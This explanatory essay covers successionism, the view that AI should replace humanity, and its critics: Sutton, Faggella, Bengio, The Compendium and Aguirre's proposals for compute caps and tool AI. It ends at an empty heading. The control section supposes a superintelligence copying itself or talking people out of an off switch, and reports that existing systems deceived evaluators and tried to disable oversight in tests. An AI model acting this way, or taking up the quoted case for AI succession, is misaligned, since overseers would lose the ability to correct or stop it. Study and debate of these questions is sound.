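# Opposition to AI replacing humanity: "Keep the Future Human", The Compendium and Yoshua Bengio's warnings

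## What is successionism, and who holds it?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The word is recent, but the idea goes back at least to the 1980s, and its defenders include a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Public opposition has formed since 2023. People in the debate often confuse three separate questions: what people in AI believe, what the technology would do regardless of those beliefs, and whether the world would be worse without humans in charge.

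### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* history of the AI race (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), loosely describes it as a machine that could do anything the brain can do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by the blog onepercentrule in *AGI And Decoding Destiny*). The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the opponents of replacement, uses a stricter definition, in which AGI combines high autonomy, high generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. A chess engine that beats every human falls well short of this because it can only play chess.

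Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the abilities of the best human experts, working alone or in groups. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend or value.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance by living much longer or thinking much faster. It does not imply replacing humans with AI, since people who want to live much longer presumably also want humanity to continue. Mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind into a computer, is harder to classify, because whether an uploaded human race has survived or been replaced by machines depends on what one thinks a human is.

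### What "replacement" can mean

In the mildest sense, replacing humanity means that machines do people's jobs. Some start-ups advertise this openly. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, cites companies such as Mechanize and Cluely, which she says have taglines promising to automate and replace all human labour.

Replacement in power means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the AI systems that shape their world, which writers on AI risk call loss of control. The definition applies whether the machines seized that power or people gradually handed it over. Replacement in existence means that no humans are left. A person could lose their job to a machine and keep their vote, or lose any say over the future and still live in great comfort, so a statement in favour of one kind of replacement is poor evidence of support for another.

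People also differ in their attitudes to replacement. Some want it, and some would accept it without working for it. Others think it is inevitable, which doesn't imply that they approve. Aguirre, for example, expects AI to prevail if the present race continues, and he wants to stop the race. Some expect humans to merge with machines, so that it would no longer make sense to ask who replaced whom. Only the first two attitudes are successionism in the strict sense, though the same person often holds two or three of the four at once.

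### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied much of successionism's vocabulary. His 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in the online collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*).

The family language rests on an argument Moravec (1991) made in *The Universal Robot*. He argued that humans inherit both DNA and culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines, and already holds far more information than the genes do. With fully intelligent robots, culture could continue without biology, which makes such robots "the children of our minds". Moravec estimated that matching the image processing of a human retina would take a billion computations per second, scaled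 that up to ten trillion for a whole brain, and expected computers to reach that speed in less than fifty years.

The same essay already contains the phrase "worthy successor". Moravec treated replacement and transformation as two descriptions of the same event. He wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced a worthy successor, or will have shaken off some of its inherited limits and turned itself into something new.

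His picture of life afterwards was surprisingly domestic. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, proposed taxing fully automated companies and paying the money out as pensions, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Humans would keep the vote and robots would never get it. Engineers would build corporate law into the machines' motives. Anyone who wanted to become a machine could do so, but would have to renounce legal standing as a human and leave Earth. At this stage, then, machines replace people in work while people stay in charge, at least on paper. (Moravec also expected the machines to nudge their customers about "like adults redirecting toddlers".)

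When Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in *Wired*, he told him that the system looked unstable, and Moravec agreed. Moravec said a company might go bankrupt and leave its research robots unsupervised in space, where they would evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In Platt's account, Moravec expected machines eventually to make humans extinct in their present form and thought this was the best thing anyone could hope for. Moravec put it more softly in a quotation from the article reproduced by Elon University, saying that the robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, told Platt that Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

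### Page's reported remark

Moravec published his views himself, but the evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page's views is much weaker because all of it is secondhand.

The *New York Times* has the fullest account. Metz and colleagues write that at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page described a digital utopia in which humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. Many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". The word, more usually spelled "speciesist", means someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

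Musk has told the story repeatedly. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that Page had called him a speciesist "for being pro-human". He repeated it under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI existed because of that insult. The story helped his case because it has him founding the company to protect humanity, but he was telling it before he sued. The *Times* reporters also spoke to two guests from the party, although they do not say which details came from those guests. The year is disputed too. Business Insider noted that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the quarrel in 2013.

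So Page probably did use the word, but it is harder to know what he was defending. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his position as letting digital minds take over, but in the *Times* version he predicted a merger and then a competition. None of these accounts includes an explanation from Page himself.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. He received the Turing Award in March 2025. He gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 7 July 2023, according to a list of his talks on the blog fishpoint. He argued that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. Jack Clark (2023) summarised the talk in *Import AI 340*, an issue of his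 AI newsletter, as saying that humanity will build machines that surpass it and then succeed it as the main force behind progress. Clark added that Sutton made no claim about machines killing anyone. Sutton expected a "comfortable retirement" for the species if people managed the transition carefully, which is almost the phrase Moravec had used thirty years earlier.

Sutton set out his reasoning at more length in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has four steps:

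1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". People who quote him tend to leave out "or augmented humans", but a future run by enhanced people would satisfy his argument as well as one run by machines. Up to this point the argument is only a forecast, and he said that it allowed for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

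Sutton's approval comes from a separate line of thought. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, he told Patel, because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Machines are designed by makers who understand them and can therefore change them, and designed machines will go on to design others. Sutton counts this shift from replication to design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He also thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers.

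Patel objected that kinship was not enough, since Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that humanity's record is not good enough to justify being very suspicious of change. He did agree that change should be voluntary.

Sutton takes the same position in an abstract, *The future of AI*, which describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure. It also opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety".

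David A. Price asked Sutton about human extinction for a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts. Sutton first compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton replied.

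### Faggella and the New York symposium

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closest of the four to wanting succession outright, but only by a "worthy successor", meaning an AI so valuable that humanity should willingly give way to it. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests "what's after man" and which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The running order for his January 2026 appearance on Robert Wright's show (Wright 2026, in *AI After Us*) included the question of whether he is a successionist and a segment on succession scenarios to avoid.

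In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, on the condition that she name nobody she quoted except the keynote speakers. She reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the idea, or how common such views are in the industry.

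Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed most visibly. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the room, and insisted that this was an option. Faggella called him brave for coming and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Faggella based his own talk on the idea that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and generate kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't humans let it? He thought it parochial to tie all moral aspiration to "23 chromosomes" forever. The audience applauded loudly.

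Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists who wanted an upgraded humanity to continue. A biologist hoped AI would work out the best way to merge with people and then direct both its own evolution and humanity's, and he accepted that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel "I'm okay with it" about the prospect of no humans surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

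That is the plainest acceptance of extinction in her report, but it comes from an unnamed man, so nobody can ask him whether he meant it. Samuel also writes as an opponent, and her article is partly a call for a new humanism. Her quotations from named people are more reliable. One is from Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022 and favours building advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

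### The case for succession and its opponents

Successionists argue that consciousness and moral value matter most, and that if AI can carry these further than humans can, and perhaps behave better too, it has the stronger claim to the future. On this view, holding AI back or binding it to human wishes would wrong a superior being, and preferring humans simply because they are human would be speciesism. Those who also think succession is inevitable add that people would do better to prepare for it than to fight it.

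Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) argues that governments should block autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI and keep AI as a tool, a position close to Carson's. *The Compendium* (2024), a long online primer by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, argues that the race to AGI threatens humanity with extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has warned publicly since 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI and that humanity might not survive it.

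## Do such beliefs drive AI development?

Successionism probably does little to drive AI development. Few people seem to want AI to take humanity's place, although nobody has measured how many do. A much more likely cause of the race is the belief that AGI is coming and that whoever builds it first will gain enormous power, which people can hold even if they want humans to stay in charge forever.

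Opponents of replacement disagree about what to blame. Bengio has warned that a handful of successionists could do great harm if they got hold of powerful AI. Leahy and his co-authors blame a wider ideology, in which successionists are only one faction.

### Bengio's warnings, 2023 to 2025

Bengio came to the subject late. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 blog post, recalls that his research career began in 1986 and that for most of it he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, his first reaction was to look for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years and signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. (He attached 90% confidence to that range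 in this post and 95% in another from the same year, so it was clearly a rough guess.)

In the other post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio addressed the question of why anyone in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. He replied that history is full of genocides and ruinous wars. Most people may be decent, he argued, but a few with violent or misguided intentions would be enough if they had access to a sufficiently dangerous technology. His example was Chaos-GPT, a joke project in which someone told an AI to destroy humanity. The AI of the time was far too weak to make any progress.

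Bengio also offered a way to estimate the risk. It uses four probabilities, all of which assume that governments bring in no relevant new regulation:

- *P*A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- *P*B is the probability that, if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- *P*C is the probability that, if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
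- *P*D is the probability that existing defences will protect people anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*A × [1 − (1 − *P*B)(1 − *P*C)] × (1 − *P*D).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of bad instruction happens, assuming the two are independent. Bengio asked experts to supply their own numbers.

Successionists matter because of *P*B, the chance that anyone at all gives the order, which depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it. If a million people have access, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If a thousand do, it is about 0.1%. Bengio similarly wrote that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. On this argument, it doesn't matter much whether successionism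 is popular.

In an interview at a summit in Montreal in September 2024, which CNBC published that November, Bengio said that some people might be happy to see machines replace humanity (the full article appears on NBC Philadelphia as *AI systems could 'turn against humans'*). "I mean, it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power," he added, and he thought they could act on the wish unless society put guardrails in place. He didn't name any of these people or say how many there were.

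In the same interview Bengio said that powerful AI systems cost billions to build and train, so very few companies and countries could make them. This changes his argument from 2023, when he was imagining an AI that a midsize company could afford. If only a handful of organisations can build such a system, a believer needs a senior job at one of them or some other way to get hold of a finished system. Far fewer people are in that position, but each of them could do more. Bengio wanted governments to make companies register their largest systems and to hold them liable for harm, both of which are much easier with a few big developers than with thousands of small ones.

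By October 2025 Bengio was emphasizing a different danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that he warned about machines that are much smarter than people and have "preservation goals" of their own, which he compared to creating a competitor to humanity. He said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The article doesn't mention successionists, who want AI to replace humanity. They make the danger worse, but it would exist without them, because a company whose staff all love humanity could still build a machine that it can't control.

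### Why researchers discount the risk

In the first of those 2023 posts, Bengio drew partly on his own experience to explain why AI researchers keep working on something that might replace humanity, even if most of them don't want that. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of AI, before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way".

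Some of Bengio's reasons were ordinary scientific judgements. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and it seemed hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody knew how to build. Other reasons were psychological. Researchers like to think of themselves as good people doing useful work and find it painful to consider that the work might be destructive, so they brush the thought aside or settle for a reassuring argument. Bengio adds that such biases probably still affect his own thinking, and that people on both sides should examine why they feel certain.

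Bengio bases this explanation on introspection and offers no data. It could also be used to dismiss almost any disagreement, since an outsider can't distinguish a researcher who has examined the argument and found it weak from one who can't face it. But Bengio knows these researchers well, and he describes them as colleagues who "share humanist values". If he is right, ordinary researchers contribute to the AI race more out of habit and self-regard than out of any wish for a successor to humanity.

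### The Compendium's account of the race

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues give ideology a much more central role. In their summary of *The Compendium*, they write that "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals" are driving a corporate race to AGI, with Big Tech behind them and nations soon to follow. The ideology they describe holds that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the great task of the age.

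*The Compendium* sorts the participants in the AGI race into five groups. Utopists, who include the leaders of the main AGI companies, want to build AGI and use it to create a utopia. Big Tech companies first funded the utopists and then joined the race themselves. Accelerationists think nearly all technological progress is good and don't want governments to interfere with it. Zealots regard superintelligence as a superior species that should control the future. Opportunists are drawn by the money and the hype.

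Only the zealots are successionists by definition. *The Compendium* treats the utopists as the main drivers of the race, and they want a splendid future for people, or at least say so. So even *The Compendium*, which treats ideology as the problem, does not hold those who want a successor mainly responsible. The boundaries between these groups are blurry, though. Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationists count as accelerationists, but a movement with no particular allegiance to biology could easily contain zealots as well.

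The Buddhism and AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026), which draws partly on *The Compendium*, traces the history behind this classification to the 1990s, long before there was any money in AGI. A small group of enthusiasts took up ideas from science fiction about machines that would surpass people. Many of them met through mailing lists and the Extropy Institute, which promoted life extension and transhumanism. Shane Legg took part in a list started by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first company set up explicitly to build general-purpose AI. They found investors partly through Yudkowsky's connections.

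Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI the following year, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were concerned about safety and wanted to outcompete OpenAI. After ChatGPT, training a leading model cost billions, so the AGI companies needed the technology giants. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Governments then began to treat AI as a matter of national strategy.

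The early part of this history is good evidence that belief came before profit, since AGI had no evident market in 2010. But the same mailing lists also produced some of AGI's strongest opponents, including Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shared intellectual background led people to take AGI seriously, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to build it.

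### The extinction argument

Leahy and his co-authors think the race will kill everyone whatever the racers want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so the best guide to what AI will be able to do is the record so far, which shows rapid progress. More resources are producing that progress, without any need for new insights.
2. As AI takes over more tasks, the gap between it and people shrinks. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it is AGI for practical purposes.
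3. AI research is work done on a computer, so AGI could do it. AI would then improve itself to superintelligence, and eventually to something like a god compared with humans.
4. Such systems would reshape the world for their own ends, and people would be powerless to stop them. The machines need not be malicious. Humans have driven many other species extinct without hating them.
5. Living safely alongside such systems would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and there probably isn't time.

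They conclude that humanity has to stop the race and build global institutions able to govern the technology.

Events since 2024 have supported the early steps. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, according to whom staff at leading AI companies were saying by early 2026 that AI already wrote a large fraction of their code. The fourth step is weaker, and several readers criticized it in the discussion under the online announcement. One complained that *The Compendium* gives no detailed argument that godlike AI would cause extinction, only the comparison with a smarter species. Another pointed out that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because as people became more capable they also set up nature reserves and started trying to bring back the mammoth. A third asked why an AI whose values differed only slightly from human ones should become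 so much more harmful as it grew more powerful, given that present chatbots mostly behave as if they understood what people want.

This last version seems the hardest to answer. A machine's power would explain why people couldn't stop it if it were indifferent to them, but not why it would be indifferent. *The Compendium* has a separate chapter on why alignment is difficult, and that difficulty is some reason to expect failure. But even if engineers get the values somewhat wrong, it doesn't follow that nobody survives.

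The authors mostly conceded the point. They said that several people, technical readers much more often than others, had found this part too thin, and that they were working on better arguments. Their reply didn't include the missing step. So the argument gives a serious reason to fear losing control, but a weaker one to expect extinction in particular.

### How common is successionism?

No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Surveys have asked how likely human extinction is, but a researcher who says 10% may be horrified by the thought or quite relaxed about it. A useful survey would also have to specify the kind of replacement.

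People online quote a figure of 5 to 10% for the share of AI developers who would accept replacement by AGI. It seems to come from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who was recalling his own conversations about extinction with people in the field. His recollection is some evidence, but he had no random sample and no fixed wording. People who talk to a safety researcher about human extinction are an unusual group, and they may say things for the sake of argument that they wouldn't put on a survey form. The true share could be well below 5% or above 10%.

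Other insiders give no numbers. Writing on a science-fiction blog, Patterson (2024) quotes Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has written about AI risk for the US State Department. Gladstone reports a "small but important contingent" of AI researchers who think it would be good for AI to replace humanity, some of whom see this as a moral imperative.

In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, David A. Price used the name "Cheerful Apocalyptics" for people untroubled by the prospect of AI pushing humanity aside. He called theirs a niche position with influential believers. His main source for how many people hold it was Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it. In the extracts on Slashdot, Lanier says such sentiments came up regularly among AI researchers at dinners and parties. He had heard people at AI conferences complain that having children makes a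 person too committed to the human species. He thought there were few real believers, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

Both observations can be true. An idea can come up at every dinner because it is fun to argue about, even if only one or two people at the table would act on it. Lanier is an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley, which may make him quicker to notice such talk. But it would also give him a motive to say that there were many believers, and he said there were few.

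Few names support the claim that successionists influence AI development. Sutton is the most eminent, but he doesn't run a big technology company or design its models, as Landymore notes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Faggella runs a podcast and symposia. Larry Page did have power, because he was running Google when it bought DeepMind. Price cites the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection, in the book *Life 3.0*, that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. If Tegmark remembered correctly, one successionist did control a leading AI laboratory.

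But none of these accounts shows that Page bought DeepMind *because* he wanted AI to succeed humanity, and Google had plenty of other reasons to want the best AI researchers in the world. The best-documented effect of successionism on the AI race is that Page's views frightened Musk into joining it. Musk says their quarrel led him to start OpenAI, although losing his stake in DeepMind seems to have played a part too.

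### The TESCREAL dispute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offered a broader version of the ideological explanation in a 2024 paper. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, summarises the thesis: the race to AGI grew out of a movement that dates from the early 1990s and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. The name is an acronym of seven overlapping schools of thought:

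- **Transhumanism**, in the sense already given.
- **Extropianism**, an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that AI will soon bring about a "singularity", a point after which machine-driven change outruns human understanding.
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space.
- **Rationalism**, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI risk.
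- **Effective altruism**, the attempt to use evidence to do the most good.
- **Longtermism**, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

Torres says the movement has become enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. Some heads of AI companies at least use its language. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for it all his life. Musk has been saying much the same since January 2026.

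The usual objection to the term TESCREAL is that it groups together people who disagree. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, a transhumanist who worked on early smartphone software asks whether accepting transhumanism, the T, commits him to all the other beliefs in the acronym. He rejects longtermism outright and says it doesn't guide his decisions.

Gebru and Torres can be right that the AGI companies came out of the TESCREAL milieu even if many people in it reject some of the seven schools the acronym names. That disagreement is a much stronger objection to using the label to infer what a particular person wants. The schools include people who want to live for a thousand years, people who want to stop AGI, and some who would be content with a universe of machines. Musk talks about the singularity and also tells juries that he founded OpenAI to protect humanity. If a company's founder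 belongs to this milieu, he probably takes AGI seriously, but that is very little evidence about whether he wants humans replaced.

TESCREAL's critics and *The Compendium* agree on much of this history but disagree about the technology. Gebru and Torres tend to treat AGI as a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, while Leahy and his co-authors think it is real, close and deadly.

### Can profit and rivalry explain the race?

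Profit and rivalry explain much of the present race. Bengio told CNBC that companies compete because they "think that the first to arrive at AGI will dominate". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes many actors in many countries developing the technology at breakneck speed, with commercial and geopolitical rivalries "drowning out" its implications for the species. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen this from the inside, but he also has a motive to blame circumstances, since a company looks better if it was caught in a race than if it chose to join one.

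The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suspects that talk of AGI serves the companies' interests. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk lends AI "a veneer of inevitability", because if one firm doesn't build AGI another will, and that it gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of existing systems. On this reading, talk of AGI can benefit a company even if its chief executive believes none of it.

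But profit can't fully explain the race. The rivalry Bengio describes also depends on companies' belief that the winner will take nearly everything. They would have less reason to race if they expected AGI to be one more product with a few competing suppliers. Profit also doesn't easily explain why DeepMind's founders chose AGI in the early years over many easier ways to get rich. Most plausibly, believers started the race, and investors and governments then made it enormous. By now it could probably continue without the believers.

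AI development could continue without the successionists. If everyone who wants AI to replace humanity resigned, the companies would lose some talented people but still have investors, customers and competitors. Many of the other employees already seem uneasy. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. They presumably wouldn't need to ask if their own companies could safely slow down alone.

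## Would AGI replace humans anyway, and could Aguirre's limits prevent it?

Aguirre thinks ordinary commercial and military competition would lead AGI to replace humans even if nobody wanted it to. His argument makes loss of control look likely if that competition continues, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. His proposed limits on computing power could slow the competition for a few years if a regulator kept lowering them. So far the US government has chosen to let AI companies regulate themselves.

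### Replacement without successionists

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI, as he defines it, could do a worker's whole job, whereas a tool only makes the worker more productive. Employers could therefore replace people with machines one for one. He thinks this explains why so much money is going into AI. People won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but a company will pay that much to replace an employee, and labour costs are a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise while machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too many.

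Competition would then push people to hand over decisions as well. A chief executive whose rivals use AGI advisers would fall behind unless she used them too, and a military commander would face the same pressure from the enemy. The advice would keep turning out to be good, though nobody could follow the reasoning behind it, and people would do little more than click "yes, go ahead". Each person would be acting sensibly, but Aguirre compares the result to oil companies and social media, which nobody can simply switch off.

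Like *The Compendium*, Aguirre expects AGI to take over AI research and improve itself, and he sees no barrier that would stop it at the human level. He concedes that this isn't inevitable, since a few developers who had AGI under control and felt no pressure to race could hold back.

Aguirre argues that control would be meaningless by the time superintelligence arrives. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. Superintelligence would also be far more complex than the people supposedly controlling it, so putting a person in charge would be like putting a fern in charge of General Motors, even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants". He supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. His rough version is that a controller needs as many knobs and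 dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom.

He uses the fern again to attack the AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but the company will look after ferns only as much as its bosses and shareholders happen to care about them.

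### Why obedience would not be enough

Suppose engineers solved alignment and AGI did exactly what its owners told it to do. Aguirre thinks their rivals would then have a reason to attack. He sees four ways for an AGI race to end:

1. An agreement or outside force stops it.
2. One side gets AGI first and stops everyone else from building it.
3. The racers destroy each other's ability to race.
4. Several of them keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

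The second ending requires the winner to disempower its rivals, some of whom have nuclear weapons and would anticipate the attempt. These rivals might begin by sabotaging training runs or chip factories, and the conflict could escalate. In the fourth ending, developers have less and less time to work on control, so the AI wins. That leaves the first ending, which Aguirre wants.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) worries about power for similar reasons. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine goes rogue. He adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

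War seems less certain than Aguirre suggests. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its first in 1964, although some Americans favoured doing so. Aguirre could answer that AGI would give its owner a much bigger advantage than a first bomb did. But he points out that the superpowers reached arms agreements once they understood that nobody could win a nuclear war, which suggests rivals can stop racing before one of them wins.

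### Is control really impossible?

The weakest part of the argument is the step from not understanding a system to not being able to control it. In the simplest form of Ashby's law, a controller that faces *D* different disturbances and has *R* different responses can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, for example, at least 10 outcomes remain.

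But the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the controller responds to them in the same way. An off switch breaks that assumption, because a computer stops when the power goes off, whatever it was doing. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. So people would need to match a superintelligence's complexity to direct everything it did, but not to shut it down. They would also have an advantage over the fern because they would have built the superintelligence, while the fern had no part in building General Motors.

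A superintelligence might anticipate the switch and copy itself elsewhere, or talk people out of using it. Ashby's law can't show whether it would want to. Aguirre argues that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. He also notes that existing systems have deceived evaluators and tried to disable oversight in tests. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but adds in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than pure mathematics and that a very different kind of AI might have provable safety properties.

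His follow-up paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), partly fills this gap. It defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that control is inherently adversarial because it sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are, so they would lose regardless of the constraints they started with. Jack Clark, discussing the paper in Import AI (2025), took it to mean that people could survive and still find they had "unwittingly disempowered and defanged the human species".

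The five-part definition makes the claim easier to test, since a system could be incomprehensible and still have a working off switch. But such a contest requires a machine whose goals differ from its overseers' goals. If alignment succeeded, people might seldom have a reason to overrule the machine, even if they were unable to.

The argument from competition doesn't depend on any of this. A hospital network or an army could have a reliable off switch for its AI and never use it, because too much would stop working. This is the most plausible way for AGI to lead to a loss of control, and it could happen even if no AI were hostile and nobody wanted AI to replace humanity.

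### Tool AI

Aguirre's alternative relies on the three properties in his definition of AGI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He draws them as overlapping circles, with the danger where all three meet. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous without being especially intelligent, and an "oracle" could answer difficult questions on any subject without acting. All of these can be Tool AI, as long as people keep guaranteed control of them.

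He uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for aircraft. Ideally, it would also include a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do it for much longer ones.

Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one very far tends to increase the others. A general and highly intelligent oracle may need only a simple program to become autonomous, one that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. Such an oracle is therefore the hardest kind of tool to keep safe, though it is also one of the most useful.

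### The four measures

Aguirre would enforce the boundary with four measures:

1. **Compute accounting.** Developers would report the computation behind any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
2. **Caps.** No model output could have more than 10²⁷ FLOP behind it, including the training of the model, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. **Strict liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would pay for any harm, even if nobody proved that they were at fault. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. Developers could claim a "safe harbour", meaning ordinary liability, by showing that a system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.
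4. **Tiered licensing.** A system with one of the three properties might need a safety case before release. One with two would need registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release. One with all three would need a government's approval before training began. Governments would prohibit anything above either cap until an international agreement raised it.

The caps depend on hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could build in secret keys so that a chip needed regular permission to keep working, or could connect only to approved chips. A regulator could check where a chip was by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light.

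Aguirre also tries to close some obvious loopholes. If a large model produces training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the computation spent on the large one. But if people train several models and throw most of them away, the computation spent on the discarded ones doesn't count.

### What the caps would allow

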